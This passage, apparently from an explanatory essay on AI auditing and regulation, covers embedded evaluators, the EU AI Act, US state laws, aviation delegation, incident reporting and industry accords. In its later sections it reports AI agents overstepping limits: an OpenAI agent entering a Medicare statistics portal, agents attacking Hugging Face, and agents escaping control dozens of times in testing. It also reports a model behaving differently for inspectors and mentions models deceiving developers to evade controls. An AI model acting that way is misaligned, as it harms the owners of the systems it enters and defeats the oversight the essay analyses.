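Altman promised evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Transluce states that its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements because OpenAI signed them voluntarily, and he considers the four organisations good choices. But he argues that the terms don't meet Altman's promise and reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found them unacceptable.

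OpenAI describes the agreements as a first phase and as part of its commitments under the White House Accord. It says each evaluator receives the access needed for its assessment, including some of the same models, source code, data and monitoring systems that OpenAI's researchers use. This is reasonable for a small pilot, because someone checking a set of tests doesn't need to see everything the company owns.

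An evaluator often can't know in advance what it will need. Suppose the wholesaler gives its auditor only the payments log, because her task is to check payments. She notices three payments to the same new supplier and wants to see who approved them. An employee in the risk department could look this up immediately, but the auditor has to ask, which would reveal to the payments team what she is looking for. Employee-like access lets an evaluator follow unexpected leads, which is a large part of the reason to put evaluators inside a company.

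Under its terms, Transluce will provide a partial remedy by publishing which access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. If OpenAI refuses very little, the gap between this access and an employee's may be small. A long list of refusals would be strong evidence for the critics, even if Transluce found nothing wrong with the tests. Transluce's six weeks don't start until December, so the agreement can't yet provide evidence either way.

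### Checking without the power to stop

Of the six duties around a rule, embedded evaluators mainly do the checking. They don't write the company's thresholds, run its governance layer, change its settings or punish a breach. They may keep their own notes, but the company creates most of the records they read. OpenAI and Anthropic also influence what gets checked, because they choose the evaluating organisations and agree the scope of each assessment.

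Evaluators' checks can still change what a company does. Transluce can take a dispute about access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the board's Safety and Security Committee. It can also go to the committee directly. An evaluator can reach people who can stop a model's release, but those people are part of OpenAI and can let the release go ahead if they disagree with the evaluator.

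Giving evaluators a veto would solve this problem, but they would later have to judge the results of their own decisions. They would also need to be available whenever the company wanted to make a change, and the company would have an even stronger motive to choose lenient ones. It therefore makes sense to let one organisation evaluate and another decide, as long as the second is also independent of the company.

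For now, the company decides whether to keep running a model after a safeguard fails. An embedded evaluator who discovers the failure can tell an engineer, an executive or perhaps a director the same day. If they all decide to carry on, she can describe the failure in her report, subject to redaction, but she can't stop the model.

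## Checks designed by regulators

A law can give outsiders the power that embedded evaluators lack by forbidding a company to sell or use a system until somebody has checked it. But legislators decide who checks it, and they often choose the company itself.

### Two routes through the EU AI Act

Suppose the wholesaler buys an AI tool that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. Annex III of the EU AI Act lists hiring as a high-risk use, so the tool's provider must complete a conformity assessment before selling it. This procedure establishes that the tool meets the Act's requirements for risk management, training data, documentation, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.

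Annex VI describes the simpler route, in which the provider assesses itself. The provider checks that its quality management system complies with the Act and compares the tool's technical documentation with the requirements. It also checks that its design process and its plan for monitoring the tool after sale match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's sign that a product meets its rules. No outsider has to read the documentation before the tool is sold, though an authority can demand it later.

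Under Annex VII, a notified body, which is an organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products, examines the provider's quality management system and documentation. The provider chooses the body and must declare that it hasn't lodged the same application with another one, so it can't apply to several at once and use the most favourable result. The notified body has full access to the training and test data, and can run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. As a last resort, it can ask for access to the model, including its parameters. A certificate for an Annex III system lasts up to four years, during which the body audits the provider periodically and must approve changes that could affect compliance.

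Article 43 determines which systems take which route.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Biometric system whose provider has fully applied the official standards | The provider or a notified body, as the provider prefers |
| Biometric system whose provider has applied the standards only in part, or for which none exist | A notified body |
| Any other Annex III system, such as one for hiring, education or credit scoring | The provider |
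| AI safety component of a regulated product, such as a lift or a toy | Whoever the law on that product names, which may be a notified body |

If a police, immigration or asylum authority will use a biometric system that needs outside assessment, a public supervisory authority does the assessment in place of a notified body.

The wholesaler's hiring tool therefore needs no outside assessment. According to the Act's recitals, legislators limited outside assessment, at least at first, because professional certifiers had little experience with these risks. The Commission can later extend Annex VII to the other uses. The caution is understandable, since a certifier who doesn't understand a hiring model could issue a certificate that offers little assurance. But it means that the provider makes the first judgement about most of the uses that legislators listed as high-risk.

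A provider can also decide that a system on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task such as sorting applications by date. The provider must document its reasons and show them to an authority on request. Systems that profile people don't qualify for this exemption, so the seller of a tool that scores applicants on their personal characteristics couldn't use it.

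If the wholesaler builds the hiring tool itself, it becomes both provider and deployer. It then assesses its own tool under Annex VI, and nobody outside the company has to review the tool before it ranks applicants. The Act still improves on a purely private arrangement, because the legislature wrote the requirements and an authority can inspect the result later.

### What the wholesaler must do as a deployer

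Even if the wholesaler buys the tool, Article 26 requires it to follow the provider's instructions and assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. A junior recruiter who isn't allowed to depart from the ranking wouldn't qualify. If the wholesaler controls the tool's input data, it must also make sure the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the tool's purpose.

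The wholesaler must also monitor the tool. If it has reason to think using the tool as instructed could endanger people's health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider and the authority. It must tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help decide about them, and tell workers and their representatives before using one on staff. The logging duties described earlier also apply.

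Article 26 does not require an outside audit. Article 27 also requires some organizations to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using a system, and to notify the authority of the results. This applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance, but not to ordinary private employers.

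These duties were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems. The 2026 amendments, known as the Omnibus, postponed them and the logging duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. One reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. Without them, providers would have had to guess what "appropriate" accuracy meant, and careless ones could have picked a definition that suited them.

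### What the Commission can inspect itself

The Act lets the European Commission investigate general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and don't go through either route. The Commission has had its full enforcement powers since August 2026. It begins by requesting documents. If these are insufficient, or if it wants to investigate an EU-wide risk, Article 92 allows it to evaluate the model. A panel of independent scientists can prompt an evaluation by issuing an alert.

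The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including its source code. It can also appoint independent experts to evaluate the model. Unlike in every arrangement with METR, Apollo or Transluce, the company doesn't choose these experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

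On paper, the Commission's powers under the EU AI Act are the strongest outside check on AI companies so far. But the Commission must know what information to ask for, whereas an evaluator with employee-like access could come across the same information by accident. The Act's duties also apply mainly to models on the EU market, so it is less clear how far these powers cover a model that a company uses only internally.

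### Three American states

The governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July. The law made Illinois the third US state to regulate the developers of the most capable models, after California and New York, and the first to require a yearly independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). It otherwise closely follows the definitions and structure of the other two states' laws, and it stops local governments in Illinois from making their own AI rules (DWT, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

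The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* sets out the audit in detail, though its wording may differ in places from the law the governor signed. The bill covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with over 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must write, publish and follow a safety framework. The bill lists ten topics for the framework, including how the developer defines its thresholds, but sets no thresholds itself.

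The developer hires the auditor. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, though the developer can require it to read them on site and can restrict note-taking. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, how it has deviated, and how good its internal controls are.

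Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The developer must also describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the information itself. This resembles the flag that makes a redacted report more informative. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted copy, and if they ask for access to the report, the developer can still make the permitted redactions. State officials may therefore know little more about the audit than anyone who reads the company's website.

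The ban on fees that depend on the result is useful, but the developer can still replace a strict auditor the following year. The audit also measures compliance with a framework the developer wrote. If the developer set a threshold too high and followed it, the auditor could correctly report full compliance.

California has taken almost the opposite approach, regulating auditors without requiring anyone to hire them. Under SB 813, a state agency must develop criteria by 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations" with proven expertise in AI risks. The law, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), lets a company pay its assessor market rates, again without tying the fee to the result. Applicants for designation propose their own tests and methods. The working groups that advise the agency must include both safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

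One earlier draft of SB 813 would have given the developer of a certified model a defence against liability for injuries, and a later draft would have made courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under the final law, an audit is relevant evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't decide it. This seems wise, since a defence against liability would have made a lenient certifier very valuable to developers.

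The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public registry of auditors. From 2029, only registered auditors may sell or conduct audits of the internal controls that California law requires for AI systems. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors may not assess their own work or seek a job with the client during the audit. They also may not assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject while employed by the client in the previous 12 months. Anyone can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the registry.

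AB 1405 requires the audit report to disclose any gaps in the auditor's access, but the report goes to the client, and the law doesn't require the client to publish it. An earlier draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with the client for a year after the audit. The final law lets them start negotiating for one the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes to be hired has some reason to please the client during the audit. Licensed accountants can follow their profession's rules instead.

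The amended text of New York's RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), requires large developers to write and follow a safety framework but does not require an audit. The framework must describe, among other things, how they use outside assessors. Developers must also send the state a summary of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally, normally every three months. The governor signed the final version on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

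The state does gain an office, DIGIT, to read what companies send. DIGIT sits inside the Department of Financial Services and can make rules to implement the law and consider further reporting requirements. Large developers must pay a proportional share of its costs, which is close to the compulsory levy that would protect a common audit fund from a boycott. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that a new centre at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. The centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The state has already opened its registration portal, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* says current guidance sets quarterly deadlines for the internal-risk summaries.

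| Law | Who writes the standard | Who picks the auditor | Who sees the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Annex VI | Legislature; standards bodies add the detail | Nobody; the provider checks itself | Authorities, on request |
| EU, Annex VII | Legislature; standards bodies add the detail | Provider, usually, from a list of authorised bodies | Provider; authorities, on request |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developer, on ten set topics | Developer | Public and state, with redactions |
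| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | State, for auditors; existing law leaves the safety framework to the developer | Company, if it wants or needs an audit | Company |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer, on ten set topics | Nobody; the law requires no audit | Public sees the framework; the state gets summaries of internal risk |

None of these laws has a regulator assign the auditor, as the Gujarat experiment did, and none has a second team routinely repeat the tests. California's registry raises the penalty for a dishonest auditor but does less to increase the chance of catching one. New York might do more to increase that chance if the Binghamton centre gets enough access to test the systems themselves. None of the three states' laws covers the wholesaler, because it doesn't train large models.

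### Employers who judged whether a law covered them

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated tool for certain hiring and promotion decisions unless an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates.

The audit compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. For each group it calculates

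impact ratio = selection rate of the group / selection rate of the most-selected group.

If a tool picks 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.28/0.40, or 0.70. The law requires the employer to publish this figure but sets no minimum for it.

The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces a person's discretion. The city's rules interpret this narrowly to mean that the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors. If the wholesaler hired in New York, it could say that its recruiters treat the score as one factor among several, and decide on that basis that it needed no audit. It wouldn't have to tell anyone about this decision.

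For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for the required audit reports and notices to candidates. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices from 13.

These numbers look like mass disobedience, but they can't prove it. Let u be the share of employers using a covered tool and c the share of those that publish an audit. If no one else publishes, the share of all employers with a published audit is

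u × c = 18/391 ≈ 4.6%.

If only 4.6% of employers use tools covered by the law, all of those employers complied, but if 46% do, only one in ten complied. An outsider can't tell which is true because each employer decides whether the law covers it and doesn't share its reasoning. A missing audit is therefore evidence of neither compliance nor violation, which is the problem the study's title refers to.

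The city's enforcement agency could have investigated, but it mostly waited for complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the agency's first two years of enforcement. The agency had received two complaints about hiring tools in that time. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's helpline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools didn't reach the right agency. Applicants also rarely know that software rejected them, so a system that depended on their complaints was likely to receive few.

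The agency had also looked at 32 companies itself and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. As with the repeat measurements in Gujarat, a second look at the same evidence produced a very different answer, but here the regulator had missed the problem. Some of the 17 might turn out to be lawful on closer inspection, but a company reading these figures could still reasonably have concluded that doing nothing carried little risk.

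A small change to the New York law would help by requiring every employer that uses software to rank applicants to file a short statement saying whether it considers the tool covered, and why. The city could then check a random sample. The AI Act's exemption for narrow tasks is better designed than the New York rule because it requires a written justification, provided somebody asks to see the justifications.

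### Boeing employees who certified Boeing's aircraft

Aviation shows what can go wrong even when a regulator has the power to stop a product. No airliner can carry passengers in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified its design. But the FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part, so for decades it has delegated some of the work to people in the industry. In the past, these people typically answered to the FAA directly. Under a newer scheme, which Boeing joined in 2009, the company selected and managed the employees who acted for the FAA. About 1,500 Boeing employees did this work, and an FAA office of roughly 45 people supervised them.

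The 737 MAX included MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down if a sensor indicated that the plane was climbing too steeply. During development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the horizontal tail in one activation from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. A single faulty sensor could trigger MCAS, as happened on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both planes crashed, killing a total of 346 people.

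The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported in 2021 that Boeing had told the FAA's flight-test staff about the stronger MCAS, but key FAA certification engineers and the officials who decided how much training pilots needed said they hadn't known. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 79 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in 2019 that nobody had evaluated MCAS as a complete, integrated function in the certification documents. The FAA could have refused the design, but it lacked the information that might have led it to do so.

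Boeing had some of that information. According to the House transport committee's 2020 report on the aircraft, a Boeing pilot in a 2012 simulator test took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. The usual assumption was that a pilot would react within four seconds. Some of the Boeing employees who represented the FAA knew about the test but didn't tell the agency. In a 2016 internal survey, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it.

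The committee also described FAA managers overruling their own specialists after Boeing objected. In one case, FAA engineers wanted better protection for the 737 MAX's rudder cables in case an engine broke apart, but managers accepted Boeing's design. More inspectors wouldn't have solved this problem, because the FAA already had engineers who saw the danger.

Congress changed the scheme in December 2020. The FAA must now approve each company employee who acts for it, and the law forbids companies from interfering with those employees' work. Manufacturers must disclose details of systems like MCAS, and the FAA must review certain safety-critical assumptions itself before it delegates the related work. But Congress kept delegation because the FAA still couldn't do all the work itself.

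These reforms helped only partly. In February 2024 an expert review ordered by Congress found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, leaving managers fewer opportunities to retaliate, but that they could still do so through pay and the ranking of staff for layoffs. In January 2024 a panel had blown off a 737 MAX in flight, this time because of a manufacturing fault. The FAA limited production and kept tighter control of inspections. It had already stopped Boeing from issuing the final airworthiness certificates for individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and for 787s in 2022. In September 2025 it let Boeing resume some of this work, with the company and the FAA issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

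Delegation does not always fail. US passenger airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, while the FAA delegated a great deal of work. Many other safeguards also made flying safe in those years, including accident investigators with no stake in the aircraft and pilots who report their own errors. AI companies are subject to far fewer such safeguards.

The self-assessment route in the AI Act delegates even more than the FAA did. Boeing's representatives had a legal duty to the regulator and a supervising office they could contact. Under Annex VI, the provider of a hiring tool appoints no one to act for the authority, which may not learn of a problem until thousands of people have applied for jobs. Delegating this much is more defensible for a hiring tool because one bad tool does much less harm than a plane crash, but that harm is also much harder to notice.

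### What regulators find difficult

A regulator has an advantage over an auditor paid by the company, because the company can't switch to another regulator. It can also hold every competitor to the same minimum standard, so a careful company doesn't lose customers to a careless one. The failures in New York City and at the FAA show that a regulator can lose much of this advantage if it relies on the companies it regulates to tell it what needs checking.

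Expertise may be scarcer in AI than in aviation. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, he argues that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role in the development team, or some of the work will go unexamined. He also thinks auditors need to talk to people, since a million documents can be as useless as none. Few public agencies could assemble such a team, and there is no agreed standard yet for what a rigorous audit involves.

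Unlike aircraft, models may behave differently depending on who is inspecting them. Krywko describes research in which Transluce kept the tasks the same but changed whom a model was told it was talking to. The model tended to answer more cautiously when the person appeared to work for an AI company. The average effect was small, but newer models' visible reasoning no longer shows that they have recognised the person. An inspector who identified herself might therefore see slightly better behaviour than the public does and have trouble detecting the difference.

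Rules also take a long time to take effect. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and its main high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years later. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate of one major model every 110 days, which would mean about 22 releases in that time. Legislators can partly avoid this problem by fixing the duties in law and leaving the technical tests to an agency, as New York has done with DIGIT's rule-making powers. But an agency that can change its rules quickly can also loosen them, and companies will lobby it to do so.

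This leads to regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. The economist George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that capture is a normal result of politics. A rule may cost each of five companies $100 million and save each member of the public a few dollars, so the companies hire lobbyists and the public hardly notices. Capture can also happen without lobbying. Chiodo describes auditors who get a desk and a badge, enjoy the Friday drinks and find it hard to criticise people who have become friends. The lawyer Lilian Edwards calls embedding "an absolute recipe for cultural capture".

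She was speaking of embedded evaluators, but the same could happen to civil servants who spend years with one company. Few people understand these models. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that a lead outside investigator of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who later joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended. There is no evidence that the marriage affected the findings. Still, a rule that excluded everyone with a friend, spouse or former colleague at an AI company might exclude most competent candidates.

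Regulators need more expertise for some duties than for others, though. Writing a good test for deceptive behaviour in a model takes rare skill, but regulators mostly need administrative competence to assign auditors at random, pay them from a levy, have a second team repeat a fifth of the tests and make companies file their reasons for claiming an exemption. The Gujarat experiment worked without officials first becoming experts in chemistry. It therefore seems sensible for regulators to start by choosing the checkers and setting the minimum standard, and to leave more of the technical method to specialists while they recruit their own.

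Regulators who rely on specialist auditors still need some expertise of their own to recognise when an auditor is wrong, and the right to see all the evidence. An agency that receives only a redacted report can't check the auditor's conclusions, however well it chose the auditor.

### A self-regulator modelled on finance

Some industry leaders would rather create a new body than wait for an agency to acquire these skills. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led standards organisation for testing advanced models, similar to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) cites CNN reporting that, by mid-September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing, but had not yet set up, a body of this kind that would test models before release.

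FINRA is a private organisation that writes rules for US brokerage firms, inspects the firms and disciplines them. Its members fund it, so it can hire people who know the business without depending on a government budget. But most brokers who deal with the public must join, so they can't escape a strict inspection by leaving and still carry on trading. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a federal agency, oversees FINRA and must approve most changes to its rules.

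Even with these powers, FINRA has missed serious fraud. Its own 2009 review found that it had received several credible warnings about investments sold by the financier Allen Stanford, years before the authorities charged him with running a Ponzi scheme. FINRA has thousands of members, so no single firm dominates its income, but a body for the most capable AI models might have only five or six. That would leave it as exposed to withheld fees as a voluntary audit fund. Its members might also agree on tests that their own models already pass and that a new competitor would find expensive.

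The White House prefers that the industry police itself, according to Curi. One official said that companies have the most expertise and "are not 12-year-olds", but also complained that they hadn't agreed on anything. Elon Musk suggested that American and Chinese companies test each other's models. Rivals would have the skill and a strong motive to find faults, but they would also have a motive to exaggerate them, and few companies would want to hand an unreleased model to a competitor.

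The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives, would make embedded evaluators mandatory, and Rubio-Licht reports that OpenAI supports it. Unlike a voluntary agreement, a legal requirement would stop a company from ending the arrangement after a bad report. It wouldn't by itself settle who chooses the evaluators or what happens after they find a fault.

Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a non-profit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The tools she lists include measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about a failed check, and a duty to fix the fault. FINRA can bar a broker from the industry, but if a voluntary AI body expelled a company for releasing a model that failed its tests, the company could keep selling the model.

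## Who must be told of a breach and who can punish it

Nobody can order a company to fix a fault without first learning of it. Suppose the payments manager suspends the €10,000 rule for ten minutes, and €14,000 that belongs to a customer goes to an unapproved firm. Her boss reads the log the next day. If he tells the customer, the wholesaler will probably have to replace the money. If he tells the bank, it may tighten its terms. If he tells neither, the wholesaler loses nothing unless someone else finds out, so he may only ask her to be more careful. The customer then loses the best chance of recovering the money, because a bank can sometimes freeze a transfer within hours but rarely after a month.

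The table follows the news of this payment through the four arrangements for the wholesaler.

| Arrangement | Who finds the breach | Whom they tell | Who can keep it from the customer | Who can punish it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One team | Payments team | The team's manager | The manager | The manager |
| Several departments | Security department or internal audit | Senior management or the board | The board | Senior management or the board |
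| Outside auditor | Auditor, at the next audit | The board | The board, unless the contract lets the auditor tell others | Senior management or the board |
| Regulator | Usually the wholesaler, sometimes an inspector | The regulator, if the law requires a report | The wholesaler, if it breaks that law | Regulator or a court |

Even with a regulator, an employee of the wholesaler is usually the first to know of a breach and must decide whether to report it. The wholesaler could remove that decision by having the layer notify the bank automatically whenever someone suspends the rule. An administrator could switch the notices off, but if the layer also sent a routine message every hour, the bank would notice when the messages stopped.

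### Twelve weeks in the Medicare case

An incident in Australia shows how much can depend on the company's decision to tell. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the national health insurance system. OpenAI was evaluating an unreleased model, and the agent was looking for information on public health spending. The main dates come from The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026):

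- **18 June:** The agent accessed non-public Medicare statistics. OpenAI later said that it had not accessed personal health records.
- **August:** OpenAI discovered the access while reviewing training incidents after its agents' attack on Hugging Face.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emailed the government at a publicly available address.
- **6 October:** Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney.

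The government learned of the breach 84 days after it happened. OpenAI took between 44 and 74 days to discover it, depending on when in August it did so, and the government found out 10 to 40 days later. A law requiring notice within three days of discovery would have removed most of the delay after discovery, but OpenAI would have needed better monitoring to discover the breach sooner.

Kwon gave two explanations for the second delay. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he also said staff had treated the matter as technical and looked for technical counterparts. Both explanations are believable, but the portal's operator didn't need a full explanation to start checking its own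 records. The company had also had an easier way to reach the government, because the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, met Sam Altman about a week before the email arrived, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

Kwon agreed that the breach might never have become known without OpenAI's email, so the company deserves some credit for disclosing something it could probably have kept secret. The admission also shows a weakness in ordinary data-breach laws. They generally put the duty to report on the organisation that holds the data, which can't report a break-in it hasn't noticed.

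OpenAI says it now notifies affected parties before it fully understands an incident, and it told the government of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours. It has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. Anthropic told the same inquiry that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of Australian government websites, but outsiders have no way to confirm that.

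Both companies said they would welcome a legal duty to report, and conceded that they currently decide for themselves whether to disclose, according to ČT24's *Austrálie zpřísní dohled nad umělou inteligencí, reaguje na incident spojený s OpenAI*. On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of an official review. It plans to introduce a bill next year and to set up a regulator that can impose heavy penalties. The recommendation on reporting is weaker than some headlines suggested, since it asks the government only to "consider" mandatory, time-bound reports, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026). But the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that national standards due by the end of 2026 would make notification compulsory.

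OpenAI is not expected to face any penalty for the Medicare breach itself. The Australian Federal Police had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government published the review's recommendations but not its findings, so the public still has to rely on OpenAI and the government for an account of what went wrong.

### The chemical industry's voluntary code

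Until such laws exist, outsiders depend largely on promises. The chemical industry provides some of the best evidence on how well companies keep unenforced promises. In 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, and chemical companies elsewhere feared that the public would blame the whole industry. The main US trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of codes on matters such as pollution, plant safety and emergency planning. Members had to commit to the codes, but in the programme's first decade the association neither required outside checks on compliance nor expelled companies that fell short.

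King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, examined whether members became cleaner anyway. They used the yearly figures on toxic emissions that US factories must report to the government, from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by how harmful it was. They compared each factory's emissions with those expected for its size and industry. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved their relative performance more slowly than non-members.

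A company could benefit from the programme's reputation whether or not it spent money on cleaner equipment, which may explain the result. But members chose to join, so they may have differed from non-members in ways the data didn't capture. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger addressed this problem in *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013) with a statistical method that separates the effect of membership from the reasons for joining. They estimated that between 1988 and 2001 membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16% compared with similar plants outside the programme.

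*Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), by the same two researchers, found the opposite for accidents. It estimated that membership prevented about three accidents per 100 plants each year, a reduction of more than two-thirds. One plausible reason is that an explosion destroys the company's own equipment and makes the news, while most of the harm from routine pollution falls on the neighbours. A voluntary code may therefore work fairly well when a breach harms the company itself.

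### What the White House Accord promises

In September 2026 another industry under public pressure made a set of promises. The leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The text, quoted at length in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), commits each company to four layers of control:

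1. Controls that monitor models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and stop them from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether these controls work and makes sure someone fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditor, and sees that the company fixes what they find.

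The Accord doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it also doesn't specify who is qualified to do the assessments or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that designed its controls, give it a narrow task and still claim to have kept the promise. Desai runs Schellman, which sells AI assessments and might gain from stricter rules on who may do them, but the omissions she describes are plain from the text. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the document names no common auditor or single testing method. The signatories will meet to set standards themselves, so the companies under audit may end up deciding what counts as independent.

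The Accord improves on early Responsible Care by including an outside check from the start. It also has only six signatories, so the public can watch each of them more closely than it could watch an entire chemical industry. But the auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board. None of the four layers requires a company to report a breach to a government, a customer or the owner of a system its agent has entered, so the Accord would not have obliged OpenAI to notify Australia any sooner.

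The Accord also has no legal force. It suggests only that turning its steps into law may make sense "over time", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. A signatory that breaks its commitments faces no penalty under the Accord itself, but it could face one under US consumer protection law, which can treat a misleading public promise as a deceptive practice.

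### Deadlines and fines

Some laws already require AI companies to report incidents, mostly to a public authority.

| Law | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Provider | 15 days at most; 10 for a death; 2 for a widespread violation or disruption of critical infrastructure |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Provider | Without undue delay; the Code of Practice sets limits of 2 to 15 days |
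| California's SB 53 | Developer of the most capable models | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developer of the most capable models | 72 hours |

The EU's maximum fines are much larger than California's or New York's. Under the AI Act, a company can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for a practice prohibited by Article 5. The limit is €15 million or 3% for most other breaches, and €7.5 million or 1% for giving authorities incorrect or misleading information. The Commission can also fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% for refusing it access or information. California's limit under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, while New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

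For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, a 3% fine would be $600 million. California's $1 million fine would equal about 26 minutes of that revenue, so it alone would hardly influence when the company releases a model. Regulators rarely impose the maximum fine, but the maximum limits how seriously a company has to take the threat.

Each law's definition of an incident also limits what must be reported. Under California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, losing control of a model counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls can also count, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An agent that quietly copied statistics from a government website would probably meet neither condition. The EU's definition of a serious incident also requires consequences such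 as serious harm to health, property or fundamental rights. None of these laws would require the wholesaler to report a €14,000 payment to the wrong firm, so its bank would have to put a notification deadline in the contract.

### California's case against OpenAI

These gaps may help explain why California relied on two older, broader laws when it sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. One bans unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other lets the state act against a public nuisance, meaning something that endangers a whole community. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* (2026) alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It also alleges that the company broke its internal policies and missed or ignored signs of escaped agents in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack,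 while assuring the public that its tests were strictly controlled.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the state that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that these are the company's own reports, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. The complaint accuses OpenAI of refusing to detail all the incidents it knows about. The state had subpoenaed information, and Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, quotes the state's claim that OpenAI answered with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages.

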